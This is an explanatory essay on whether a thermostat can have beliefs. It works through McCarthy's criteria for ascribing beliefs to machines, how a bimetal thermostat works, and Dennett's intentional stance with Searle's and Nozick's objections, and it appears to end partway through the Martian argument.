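# Does a thermostat have beliefs? The test case of McCarthy, Dennett and Searle

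## The device and the question

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by switching a heater on and off. Philosophers of mind also use it as a standard test case for what it takes to have a belief, because it is about the simplest machine that people naturally describe as "thinking" something, such as that the room is too cold. John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, held that this description can be legitimate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the thermostat to argue that the difference between it and a person is one of degree. The philosopher John Searle replied that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs is false for that very reason.

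McCarthy came to the question from artificial intelligence. He expected that people would soon want to say that a machine knows a customer wants a seat to Boston, could supply one, and won't. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he asked when people would be entitled to talk that way. He conceded that nobody needs the word "belief" to understand a thermostat. He chose the thermostat because such a simple case shows clearly what ascribing a belief involves, and partly, he admitted, to provoke readers who thought all such talk sloppy. He did not think complexity was what mattered. In a note, he observed that a car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to find any beliefs to ascribe to a car.

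### How a room thermostat works

The working part of an old-fashioned room thermostat is a bimetal strip, made of two thin strips of different metals bonded face to face. Metals expand as they warm, some more than others. The change in length is ΔL = αL₀ΔT, where L₀ is the original length, ΔT is the change in temperature and α is a constant for each metal. *Bimetallic strip*, a lecture-demonstration page from the physics department at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives α as 18 to 19 millionths per degree Celsius for brass and 10.8 to 12.5 for steel. If a ten-centimetre strip of brass and steel warms by two degrees, the brass alone would grow by nearly four thousandths of a millimetre and the steel by a little over two. The bond stops the layers from sliding past each other, so the strip bends, with the brass on the outside of the curve. Its free end moves much farther than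 either layer lengthens, far enough to work a switch.

In a room thermostat the strip usually forms a coil. One end is attached to the mechanism that the temperature dial turns, and the free end sits close to an electrical contact in the furnace's circuit. As the room cools, the free end moves towards the contact until it touches it, which closes the circuit and lights the furnace. As the room warms, the end pulls away and the furnace stops. Turning the dial moves the whole coil, so the free end meets the contact at a different temperature. Because both the dial setting and the room's temperature change the gap between strip and contact, the thermostat responds to the difference between the two temperatures without any part subtracting one number from another.

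Engineers call this a feedback controller, a device that measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Its action changes what it measures next. The furnace warms the room, the room warms the strip, and the strip opens the switch that started the furnace. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, takes the household furnace as its first example. One of the textbook's authors renovated his kitchen and put the new ovens against a wall that had the thermostat on its other side. Now, when dinner is baking on a cold day, his study gets cold unless he resets the dial. The strip responds to its own temperature, which is usually close to that of the house because of where someone hung the thermostat.

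A thermostat that switched at exactly the target temperature would turn the heating on and off continually, and the switch would wear out, as the University of Edinburgh's *Operation of the Control Loop* warns about a similar water heater. Designers therefore include a dead band, a range around the target in which the thermostat leaves the heating as it is. In many household models, a small magnet creates this band by holding the contact shut until the strip has bent well past the point where the contact first closed. Some models also have a short wire that gently heats the strip while the furnace runs. This keeps the strip slightly warmer than the air it measures, so the heat goes off a little early and the room does not overshoot the target.

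### The reference thermostat

Real thermostats differ in all these details, and an argument about belief can easily slide from one model to another. It helps to fix one. The reference thermostat has a target of 20 °C and no heating wire. It turns the heat on when the temperature is 19 °C or below, turns it off at 21 °C or above, and changes nothing in between. McCarthy's own example had the same two-degree band. If T is the present temperature, the rule is:

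- if T ≤ 19, the switch is on;
- if T ≥ 21, the switch is off;
- if 19 < T < 21, the switch stays where it was.

Here is an invented winter morning, in a house that warms faster than it cools:

| Time | Temperature | What the rule requires | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | 18 °C | turn on | on |
| 6:40 | 20 °C | no change | on |
| 7:00 | 21 °C | turn off | off |
| 8:00 | 20 °C | no change | off |
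| 9:00 | 19 °C | turn on | on |
| 9:20 | 20 °C | no change | on |

The room is at 20 °C three times, with the switch on the first time, off the second and on the third. Knowing the temperature at those moments is therefore not enough to tell whether the furnace is running. That also depends on whether the room last reached the lower or the upper limit, and the thermostat's only record of this is the position of its switch, which serves as a one-bit memory.

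The strip has much the same bend at 6:40 and at 8:00, but the switch is in opposite positions. Anyone who wants to say what the thermostat "believes" at 20 °C therefore has to decide whether the belief corresponds to the bend of the strip or the position of the switch.

### Belief, content and literal ascription

A woman sees water running down her window and takes an umbrella to the bus stop because she believes that it is raining. If the water came from a neighbour's hose, her belief is false, but it still explains why she took the umbrella. In this report, "belief" means a state that represents the world as being some way, can be true or false, and helps to guide action. The content of a belief is what it represents as being the case, in this example that it is raining. A French speaker can have a belief with the same content and express it in different words. Searle (1980) writes in *Minds,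 Brains, and Programs* that a belief has no fixed verbal shape, because different languages can express it in any number of ways.

The woman's belief is about the weather. Philosophers call this property of being about something "intentionality", a misleading term because it has no special connection to intending. Searle defines it as the feature by which certain mental states are directed at objects and states of affairs in the world. Beliefs and desires have this feature, but a general anxiety that isn't about anything does not.

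Beliefs and desires differ in what should change when they don't match the world. If a woman believes it is raining and the street turns out to be dry, her belief is wrong and she ought to drop it. If her husband wants rain for the garden, the dry street leaves his desire unsatisfied but not mistaken, and he may fetch a watering can. This contrast is usually called direction of fit, and it probably explains much of the thermostat's appeal as an example. The thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature of the room, rather as a belief ought to follow the facts. The dial stays where it is and the furnace brings the room into line with it, rather as a person changes things to satisfy a desire. A car engine has no such obvious pair. The dispute is about whether this resemblance amounts to belief and desire.

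To ascribe a belief to something is to say that it has that belief. An ascription is literal when the speaker means it as true, using the word in the same sense as for people. People usually mean it literally when they say of someone, "she thinks the bus leaves at ten." They also say that the car doesn't want to start, without meaning it literally. Searle's examples of nonliteral ascription include the automatic door that "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Most owners who say that the dog thinks there is food in the bag are speaking literally, or believe they are. When someone ascribes a belief to a thermostat, it is often unclear, sometimes even to the speaker, whether the ascription is literal.

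### The order of events

McCarthy's draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, in a file dated 29 April 1976, already contains the sentence "Machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". It also includes the two-degree band and the three beliefs he ascribed to the device, but not the goal he later added. A second draft, from December 1976, keeps the sentence. The finished paper came out as a Stanford memo in March 1979 and, later or earlier that year, in a collection edited by Martin Ringle. Dennett lectured at Oxford that November on the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, and published the lecture in a 1981 volume. Searle's article appeared in the September 1980 issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints replies alongside its main articles. Searle quoted McCarthy's sentence and rejected it as part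 of a larger argument that running a program is never enough for a mind. The journal printed replies from both McCarthy and Dennett, followed by Searle's answer to his critics. McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) is in a file dated 16 April, five months before the issue appeared. Dennett's thermostat therefore appeared in print after Searle's attack, although he had given the lecture before it.

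### Four verdicts

Suppose the room is at 18 °C at 6:00 one morning, and somebody says, "The thermostat believes that the room is too cold." Someone assessing that claim might say any of four things about it.

"The thermostat believes the room is too cold" may be true in the same sense as it would be of a person shivering in that room. Searle took McCarthy to be saying this, and his reading is somewhat understandable, because McCarthy wrote that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it does about a person. Anyone who accepts this view must also account for everything else that normally comes with belief. The shivering person can connect the cold with an open window, doubt the feeling, or be talked out of it by a friend with a thermometer, but the reference thermostat can do none of these things.

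A more cautious judge says that the sentence is literally true but that very little follows from it. On this view, the thermostat has a belief because it has a state that is about the room, can be wrong and controls the furnace. Richer believers also doubt and draw conclusions, but a thing can have beliefs without doing either. McCarthy makes a comparison that suits this view in his comments on Searle. He says that ascribing beliefs to thermostats is like including 0 and 1 in the number system, although nobody would need a number system if they dealt only with empty sets and single objects. This view differs from the bolder verdict on how much a hearer may infer from the word "believes" alone.

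Or the sentence may be useful without being literally true. Suppose the textbook author with the badly placed ovens says that the thermostat thinks the house is warm. He has found the fault, and can fix it by moving the thermostat or resetting the dial. On this view, his remark serves his purpose but doesn't report a belief in the thermostat, much as an electrician might find it convenient to say that the current wants to get to earth.

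The last possibility is that the thermostat has no beliefs, as the previous judge held, and that saying it does is not useful either. On this view, "The strip has bent and closed the circuit" describes everything that happened in no more words, and nobody will mistake it for psychology. Searle does not fit neatly into either view. He thought it natural for people to speak this way about their tools, but he also thought that such remarks prove nothing and are false if taken literally.

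These verdicts do not all depend on the same kind of evidence. We can test whether belief talk is useful by applying it to working and broken thermostats and seeing whether it helps us predict or repair them in ways that a plainer description would not. Whether the talk is literal depends on what a belief is, and many good predictions might not settle that. Each section below therefore covers one test relevant to choosing a verdict, starting with McCarthy's, which requires anyone who ascribes beliefs to a machine to write down which beliefs it has in each state.

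## Writing down what the thermostat believes: McCarthy's procedure

McCarthy wanted anyone who says that a thermostat thinks the room is cold to specify what it believes in each of its states, what it never believes, and why that list is better than some other list. He also considered mental qualities one at a time. He held that a machine could have beliefs without having a sense of humour, and he would not try to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". He thought present machines had "rather varied little minds", so each needed its own list of mental qualities.

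### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps people understand how the machine is built, what it did or will do, or how to repair or improve it. He thought, roughly, that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but hardly useful. Ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

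The phrase "the same information" is vague. A visitor who hears that her host believes the room is too cold learns that the host will probably do something to warm it, and she would learn the same about the thermostat if she heard that it had this belief. But a person's belief involves much else that a thermostat's doesn't, and McCarthy never said how much the two must share. The criteria he went on to list are probably best read as his answer.

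He put the question of usefulness in its hardest form. Suppose an engineer has the complete listing of a computer program. She could work out everything it will do by simulating it, without ever using the word "belief". McCarthy gave six reasons why she might use it anyway:

- She may know the program but be unable to see its present state, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what she can find out about that state.
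- A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or she may lack the data to start it, while a prediction from beliefs needs no computer.
- Beliefs may yield general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would give her.
- They may be easier to understand than the listing.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. She can diagnose a false belief first, and then read only enough of the code to find how the program stores that belief and what caused it.
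- A difference in beliefs may be the best way to describe how two programs differ.

Few of these reasons apply to the reference thermostat. Anyone who takes the cover off can see its state, there is nothing to simulate, and three lines of rules already cover everything that can be said about it in general. Debugging and comparison are more promising reasons. A bimetal thermostat and an electronic one may have no parts in common, but "it believes the room is too cold" describes both, and McCarthy noted that beliefs vary less across thermostats than mechanisms do.

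All six reasons concern the limits of what people can find out. McCarthy compared them with the reasons for describing a computer at several levels. A circuit designer can ignore the chemistry of transistors, and a programmer can completely ignore the circuits, because the program's own variables determine the result. But McCarthy thought that a description of a person in terms of beliefs is always incomplete, and that people can't fully predict from it what the person will do.

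### Skiing and approximate theories

The engineer now has two accounts of one machine, a physical one and one in terms of beliefs. To explain how they fit together, McCarthy used the example of two ski instructors arguing about a student's fall. One says the student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees in the turn. The other says he fell because he didn't put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that the first instructor was right, without trying to imagine a complete world that matches the real one except for the student's knees. McCarthy argued that they can agree because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight are separate variables, so a skier can change one and keep the other.

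He made the same point with numbers. Let u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5, and suppose that x, y and z are all 1. Within this theory, "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true because y and z stay at 1 when we suppose that x is 2. In the real world, changing x might also change y to 3, and then u might not be 5.

The general form uses a detailed theory T, whose variable s gives the state of the world, and a rougher theory T′ with its own state s′. The formula atp(s, T′) means that the rough theory is applicable in state s, and corr(s, s′) means that the two states correspond. McCarthy then required:

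- ∀s (atp(s, T′) → ∃s′ corr(s, s′))
- ∀s ∀s′ (corr(s, s′) → f(s) = f′(s′))

Wherever the rough theory applies, each state of the detailed theory has a corresponding state in the rough one, and the two theories give the same values for certain quantities f. The rough theory may also contain quantities that have no counterpart in the detailed theory. McCarthy described a concept that has meaning only within such a theory as defined relative to an approximate theory.

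For the thermostat, T is the physics of the strip, contact and magnet, and a state of T′ consists of a belief and a goal. The two theories agree about when a signal goes to the furnace, but T′ stops applying if somebody snaps the strip. In T′ we can test the sentence "if the thermostat had believed the room was too hot, it would have turned the heat off" by changing the belief and keeping the goal, and we find that it is true. No single change in T corresponds to this, because the room might have been hotter, or someone might have turned down the dial or pushed the strip. McCarthy accepted that a useful concept "may seem to vanish if examined too closely", and the thermostat's belief seems to vanish when we look for it in the physical parts.

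McCarthy also separated questions within an approximate theory from the question of whether to accept the theory. What the thermostat believes at 18 °C is a question within the theory, so people who disagree about minds can still agree on the answer. Someone could agree that every entry in a table of the thermostat's beliefs is correct within the theory and still reject the theory.

### The belief predicate and its criteria

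The first step in writing such a table is to choose a language, and McCarthy allowed any that is convenient. The machine need not contain the sentences in any form, so an English speaker can describe a dog's beliefs in English or French.

The next step is to define B(s, p), which is true if and only if the machine believes sentence p when it is in state s. This definition is structural because it depends on the machine's state rather than its behaviour. McCarthy distrusted behavioural definitions of belief because one mental state can stop another from showing. His example was that he might think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so.

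We can write a predicate like this for a particular machine when we know how it works. McCarthy thought it impossible to write one that would cover every machine in every world. For the general case, he offered a way of judging predicates, written β(W, M, B), which means that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. He called this a second-order definition because it applies to a predicate and not directly to a machine. A predicate is good if the beliefs it ascribes match our ideas of what the machine would believe, whether or not they are true, so a good predicate for a faulty thermostat will include false beliefs.

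McCarthy listed seven criteria for a belief predicate. The machine's beliefs in any state should include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of them. They should change in a reasonable way and not too fast, and new ones should come from observation, messages or older beliefs. They should be as consistent as possible, though he expected that we would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines, as we do to people. Some beliefs can express goals, in the form "it would be good if ...", and the machine should then do what it believes will achieve them. He preferred predicates that explained more behaviour in this way. If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. We will sometimes want to include beliefs about its own mental state, such as that it doesn't know how to get to Boston.

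The last criterion is economy: we should ascribe as few beliefs as possible, and they should change as little as possible from state to state, provided that they still account for the machine's behaviour and internal changes. McCarthy made part of this precise by saying that we should choose belief predicate B₁ over B₂ if B₂ ascribes every belief that B₁ does and more, and B₁ accounts for all the same outputs and state changes. He also preferred a predicate that fits a whole family of machines to one that fits a single machine.

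### Three beliefs and a goal

McCarthy's simplest predicate for a thermostat uses three sentences, which he assigned to its states "in the obvious way". For the reference thermostat, with its dial at 20 °C, the obvious way is presumably this:

- at 19 °C or below, it believes "The room is too cold";
- at 21 °C or above, it believes "The room is too hot";
- in between, it believes "The room is OK".

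The thermostat also has the goal "The room should be OK" in every state. Because the goal never changes, we can't use it to tell which state the thermostat is in. But it helps distinguish a thermostat from other machines, which is one of McCarthy's purposes for ascriptions.

McCarthy ascribed no other beliefs to the thermostat. It has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not to the thermostat. No part of the thermostat needs to correspond to "room" or "cold" separately. In *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983), he added that an electric blanket's thermostat can "think" the room is hot without any numerical concept of temperature.

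Here is how the predicate does on each criterion:

| Criterion | What happens with the reference thermostat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | "The room is too cold" implies "The room is not too hot", which is missing from the list | Passes only if the language has no "not" |
| Reasonable change | Each new belief comes from the strip; on the sample winter morning there are five changes in over three hours | Passes |
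| Consistency | It never has two of the three beliefs at once | Passes |
| Action that serves the goal | It signals for heat when it believes the room too cold, and stops the heat when it believes the room too hot | Passes for every signal, but leaves open whether the furnace is running at 20 °C |
| Sincere communication | It sends commands and makes no assertions | Does not apply |
| Introspective beliefs | Nothing it does calls for any | None needed |
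| Economy | Three sentences and one goal | Doubtful, because "The room is OK" may do no work |

In his own, shorter check, McCarthy wrote that the thermostat's beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to action that fits its goal, and that the thermostat does no reasoning. He said the beliefs are consistent because they are independent of one another. But they can't be independent, since a room that is too hot is not too cold. They are consistent because the thermostat has only one at a time.

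McCarthy also described a slightly more complex predicate, on which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. Suppose the room is at 21 °C and a guest turns the dial from 20 to 23. On the simple predicate, the thermostat stops believing that the room is too hot and starts believing that it is too cold, although the room hasn't changed. On the complex one, it still believes that the temperature is 21, and only its belief about what the temperature should be changes. The complex predicate matches the thermostat's parts fairly well, because the bend of the coil depends on the room's temperature and the position of its mounting depends on the dial. But it needs a separate sentence for every temperature we distinguish. McCarthy wasn't sure which predicate was better, but he would use the complex one if he wanted to consider errors in the thermometer.

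### The missing third state

A predicate assigns beliefs to states, and the thermostat's switch has only two positions. If the state is only the switch's position, there is no third state for the belief "The room is OK". To get three beliefs, we have to count the bend of the strip as part of the state.

That helps less than it seems to, because the strip bends smoothly and nothing in its bending marks 19 or 21 °C. Those temperatures matter because the switch moves there, and each matters in only one position of the switch. While the furnace is on, nothing changes as the room warms past 19 °C, and the furnace keeps running until 21. While the furnace is off, 21 °C is just as unimportant. At any moment, the thermostat responds to only one limit. The person who writes the predicate puts the two limits together and calls the range between them "OK".

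The economy criterion makes this worse. If we delete "The room is OK" from McCarthy's predicate, the thermostat believes nothing between 19 and 21 °C. Every belief on this shorter list is also on his, and the shorter list accounts for the same signals, because the thermostat sends none in that range. By his own rule, we should choose the shorter list. A thermostat with no beliefs about the room needs no reason to do nothing, so it wouldn't help a defender to say that the middle belief supplies one. That belief makes the table look more like a description of somebody's opinions, but it explains nothing more.

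### Two predicates that both pass

The switch can also have a predicate of its own. Let the thermostat believe that the room is too cold whenever the switch is on, and too hot whenever it is off. On the sample morning the two predicates compare as follows:

| Time | Temperature | Switch | McCarthy's predicate | Switch predicate | Common to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | 18 °C | on | too cold | too cold | too cold |
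| 6:40 | 20 °C | on | OK | too cold | none |
| 7:00 | 21 °C | off | too hot | too hot | too hot |
| 8:00 | 20 °C | off | OK | too hot | none |
| 9:00 | 19 °C | on | too cold | too cold | too cold |
| 9:20 | 20 °C | on | OK | too cold | none |

The switch predicate explains why the furnace is running at 6:40 and not at 8:00, which McCarthy's can't do. It also needs only two sentences instead of three, and the belief changes twice during the morning instead of five times. Its weakness is that a belief outlasts the observation that produced it, so at 6:40 the thermostat still believes that a comfortable room is too cold. But a good predicate may include false beliefs like this one. Someone who comes in frozen may also go on thinking the room is cold for a while after it has warmed up.

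McCarthy's rule for this situation is that a system believes p in state s only if every reasonably good predicate makes B(s, p) true, so we keep only the beliefs that the good predicates have in common. Here, that leaves "too cold" at 19 °C and below, "too hot" at 21 °C and above, and no belief in between, which is the same list we got by appealing to economy.

The richer predicate causes more trouble because its sentences, "The temperature is 18 °C" and "The temperature should be 20 °C", are different from "The room is too cold". If we count all three predicates as reasonably good and compare them sentence by sentence, they share no sentence in any state, so the thermostat has no beliefs. We can avoid this by adding "The room is too cold" to the richer predicate as an obvious consequence of its other beliefs. But the longer list does worse on McCarthy's criterion of economy, and he gave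 no weights for trading one criterion against another.

McCarthy knew his criteria were vague and thought they should stay rather vague. He admitted that it would be bad if widely different ascriptions of belief all met them, but he didn't expect this for systems of practical interest. If it happened, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what our acquaintances believe. He compared the problem to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that a solution is unique but people almost never find two, "except for very short cryptograms".

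Like a very short cryptogram, a thermostat offers hardly anything to test an interpretation against. It has only two or three beliefs, whereas a person has a great many that limit one another, so a wrong guess about one soon conflicts with others. The thermostat's ambiguity is therefore no evidence that the method fails for people. But McCarthy's argument for a single answer is weak for the thermostat, which he chose for its simplicity. In practice this matters little, because his predicate and the switch predicate disagree only within a two-degree band. At 18 °C, both include the belief that the room is too cold.

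### Broken thermostats, stones and cars

If ascribing beliefs to machines is useful, it should help when something breaks, and McCarthy gave an example from his home. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs signaled a central system to let hot water into each area, and another thermostat controlled the furnace that heated the water. One day it was too hot upstairs. He thought that either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. By his account, neither had made a mistake, and the downstairs controller had tried to turn off the flow of water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

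The mental words sort the possible faults. A false belief suggests a problem with a sensor, while a failed attempt suggests a problem somewhere between the switch and the hot water. But a checklist of "sensor, switch, valve" would sort them just as well, and McCarthy didn't claim that thinking about beliefs found the fault, which was found by a plumber who came back later to replace the valve.

The story shows more clearly what McCarthy would not ascribe to the system. It couldn't turn off the water, but he saw no reason to say it knew this, and it had no way to report the failure or allow for it. The household got round the problem by shutting everything down until the whole house had cooled, then letting both parts warm up together. McCarthy wrote that the system was physically capable of doing the same but had neither the knowledge nor the will. He would have ascribed more beliefs to a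 system that could tell whether its actions had succeeded.

Next, McCarthy imagined a thermostat with its wires to the furnace cut. He wanted to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help somebody repair it. He argued that we are entitled to think of the object as a broken temperature control system and not merely as a collection of parts.

This is harder to reconcile with the criteria than he acknowledged. After the cut, nothing the thermostat does affects the room, so its beliefs have no action to explain. Considered alone, it would be better described by a predicate that ascribes no beliefs to it. McCarthy also used economy to deny beliefs to stones, or at least to stones that "don't change and don't behave". A stone in the sun does change, since it warms and expands much as the strip does, but it doesn't do anything that a goal would help to explain.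 The thermostat with cut wires is in much the same position, except that we have already classed it as a damaged member of a family of machines for which a belief predicate works. So whether an object has beliefs depends partly on how we classify it before we apply the criteria.

McCarthy could ascribe hardly any beliefs to cars, and he thought the same might be true of a computer's basic hardware without its program. He didn't explain why, but his criteria suggest a reason. Most of what a car does follows the driver's goals, and a short list of beliefs about the world, together with a goal of the car's own, would explain little of it. The thermostat in many engines' cooling systems would be a better candidate for beliefs, and whatever we decide about the one on the wall ought to hold for it too.

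### Zero, one and the electric blanket

McCarthy admitted that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is "of modest intellectual benefit". He defended it with the comparison to numbers that he also used against Searle. The fullest version is in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), an essay he drafted that May for *Psychology Today*. There he compares the thermostat to the number one, a simple limiting case; a stone would be zero. In a July draft, *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), he added that leaving out the easy cases is like starting the number system at two, on the grounds that nobody needs to count a single thing.

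McCarthy's comparison with zero makes it reasonable to say that thermostats have beliefs, but it doesn't show that we have to. Mathematicians keep zero because arithmetic without it is full of exceptions. Five minus five, for instance, would have no answer. McCarthy's nearest equivalent to a law of belief was his principle of rationality, that a system does what it thinks will achieve its goals. This principle covers thermostats without any special clause, which is a reason to include them, but it would work just as well for people and computer programs if we excluded thermostats.

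In *Notes on article for Psychology Today*, his notes for the essay, McCarthy gives a better reason for spending so long on an easy example. Talking about beliefs is most useful when we have no other way to say what we know about a system. But if we studied only such systems, he wrote, belief talk would always be mysterious. With a thermostat, we can write down the beliefs, then open it up and see what they correspond to.

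McCarthy found a practical use for belief talk in an electric blanket's thermostat. The blanket's instructions told owners to keep the control somewhere neither hotter nor colder than the room. They warned that a control on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold, while one on a draughty window sill would "think" the room was cold and overheat the bed. In the August draft of *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy said that the makers could have left off the quotation marks. He admitted that most people don't need the word "think" to understand such a control, but said it probably helped some of them.

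He offered no evidence about the customers, though it is easy to see how the word would help them. "The control responds to the temperature where you put it" is just as short and more exact, but the owner has to work out which way the error goes and what will happen to the bed. The word makes this easier because anyone who has dealt with a mistaken person already knows how to work out the effects of a mistake.

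The same draft describes an imaginary climate controller, ten or twenty years in the future, that knows what temperature each member of the family likes and works out compromises. If the room is uncomfortable, the controller may be keeping it hot in case Grandpa comes in, or may have mistaken someone else for him. A child who can't read the manual could still say, "Tell it Grandpa's not here now." McCarthy thought that the real benefit of ascribing beliefs comes with machines like this, which only an expert, or nobody, understands physically. Computer operating systems were already close to this in 1979. If one refused to run a job, perhaps it believed that the user's account was exhausted, and someone who knew surprisingly little about the program could often check this.

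In *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) reads the 1983 essay as mostly defending the practice of imagining a program's state of mind to debug it, where there is little risk of mistaking the program for a person. She doubts that the defence extends to a language model talking to someone who is suicidal. The model may speak as though it fully understands, and assuming that it does may harm the person. McCarthy himself warned that humans "can easily fool ourselves when there is something we want to believe". A blanket control is a safe example partly because few people want to believe anything about it.

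By that December McCarthy had gone further, proposing in the unfinished paper *Ascriptionism* (1983) that things have beliefs only in the sense that people can usefully ascribe beliefs to them. He also called it unfruitful to study belief through limiting cases and recommended studying central ones, such as a child who says that the dog thinks the bone is in her left hand. This advice is odd given his years of using the thermostat as an example, though he had used it mainly to show how ascription works, not to find the exact point where belief begins.

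The new doctrine also removes the distinction between legitimate and useful ascriptions of belief, which McCarthy had relied on in 1979. He could then treat ascribing beliefs to the thermostat as legitimate even if it was hardly useful. If having a belief just is being something to which people can usefully ascribe one, that lack of usefulness becomes a serious problem for the claim that the thermostat has beliefs. The claim then depends on examples like the blanket, and on whether the word "think" helps anyone predict what the control will do. Dennett made prediction the test, and McCarthy thought Dennett's reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines were very similar to his own.

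## Asking whether the ascription predicts anything: Dennett's test

Dennett's test is simpler than McCarthy's. Under it, a thing has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behavior well enough by treating it as though it had them. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three strategies for predicting what things will do, which he called stances.

### Three stances on one thermostat

At 6:00, the reference thermostat's dial is set to 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C. To predict what the thermostat will do from the physical stance, you use what it is made of and the laws of physics. You would measure the strip, look up how much each metal expands, allow for the magnet, and calculate that the free end has reached the contact. This is a lot of work for one switch, but in principle the method never fails. Dennett's example of a case that needs the physical stance is an alarm clock pumped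 full of liquid helium.

From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that a device will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who knows that the thermostat has a band from 19 to 21 °C can predict just as easily that it will turn the heat on at 18. This prediction fails if the thermostat is broken.

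To take the intentional stance toward a thing, you treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires if the beliefs are true. As a first rule, you assume that it believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and available through its experience. The thermostat is in contact with the air of the room, and its purpose is to keep the room at 20 °C. When the temperature falls below that, it ought to believe that the room is too cold and want it warmer. The only thing it can do about that is turn on the heat, so you predict that it will.

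All three stances lead to the same prediction at 6:00, but not at 6:40, when the room has reached 20 °C. The physicist knows that the magnet is still holding the contact shut, and the designer knows that the room last touched the lower limit, so both expect the furnace to be running. The intentional stance predicts that the heat will be off, because a rational agent that wanted 20 °C and knew the room had reached it would turn the heat off. We can correct this prediction by assuming that the thermostat also wants to avoid wearing out its switch. We would then expect it to leave the heat on at 6:40 and off at 8:00, as the real one does. But we would be unlikely to think of that desire unless we already knew why designers include a dead band.

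### Reliable and voluminous prediction

Dennett holds that anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", which is a much stronger claim than that the stance is useful. In his view, to be a believer is just to be reliably and voluminously predictable in this way, and to have a particular belief is just for that belief to appear in the most predictive interpretation.

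This standard helps us choose between the switch predicate and McCarthy's own, a choice McCarthy's criteria left open. Only the switch predicate lets us predict whether the furnace will be running at 20 °C, so Dennett should prefer it, even though it gives the thermostat a false belief about the room for part of every heating cycle.

The thesis seems to count far too many things as believers. Dennett says that the strategy works on people almost all the time, on most other mammals, and even on clams. He adds that gardeners where spring storms come late should plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. His hardest case is the lectern he was speaking from. If we treat it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put.

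Dennett answers that ascribing a belief and a desire to the lectern teaches us nothing, because we already knew it would do nothing and made up the belief and desire to fit. *Get Real* (Dennett, 1994), a later reply to his critics, defends this answer and explains that he wrote "voluminously" because a single successful prediction counts for almost nothing. With a person, we can produce as many new predictions as we like by asking what it would be rational to do, and most of them turn out much better than chance.

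The thermostat does better than the lectern, because it does different things at different times and someone who has never watched it can predict which it will do. But although you could make a correct prediction about it every minute over a winter, nearly all of them would be instances of two generalisations, that it turns the heat on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. Dennett never says how much variety in the predictions is enough.

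Dennett also considers an engineer who understands the thermostat completely. He grants that talk of a simple thermostat's beliefs is a "handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people with little mechanical aptitude, and that the engineer can do without it. But he thinks it would be intolerable if the thermostat were a believer for them and not for her. He therefore says that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work if we did is an objective fact, the same for everyone.

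This reply is hard to reconcile with what Dennett said about the lectern. The lectern failed partly because the intentional stance gave us no predictive power that we didn't already have, but the stance doesn't help an engineer predict the thermostat any better either. If the stance only has to predict successfully, the lectern passes too, and if it has to improve on what we already knew, the answer depends on who is asking. Dennett's other objection still separates the two cases, because we tailored the lectern's beliefs to fit its behaviour, whereas the thermostat's follow from a recipe that we could write down before seeing it work.

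### The Martians and the spark plugs

The philosopher Robert Nozick extended the engineer's objection to Dennett from thermostats to people. He imagined Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict everything we do from the motions of particles, including where the stock market will close days from now, without needing to think of anyone as believing anything. This raises the question of whether we are believers only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves.

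Dennett replied that the Martians would predict every event and still miss something real. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they can calculate the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would miss that each is a way of ordering 500 shares. Dennett compared them to someone who doesn't understand an engine because he hasn't realised that various devices could replace the spark plugs and do the same job.

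He then imagined a contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer the phone in her kitchen. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after tracing an enormous number of physical interactions, including those that make the driver slow down at a junction and avoid a collision. To anyone without the intentional stance, the human's success on so little information would look like magic.

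At first this reply seems to justify ascribing beliefs to the thermostat too. A Martian who followed the particles in a bimetal thermostat and in an electronic one might miss a real pattern, which is that both do the same thing at the same temperatures.

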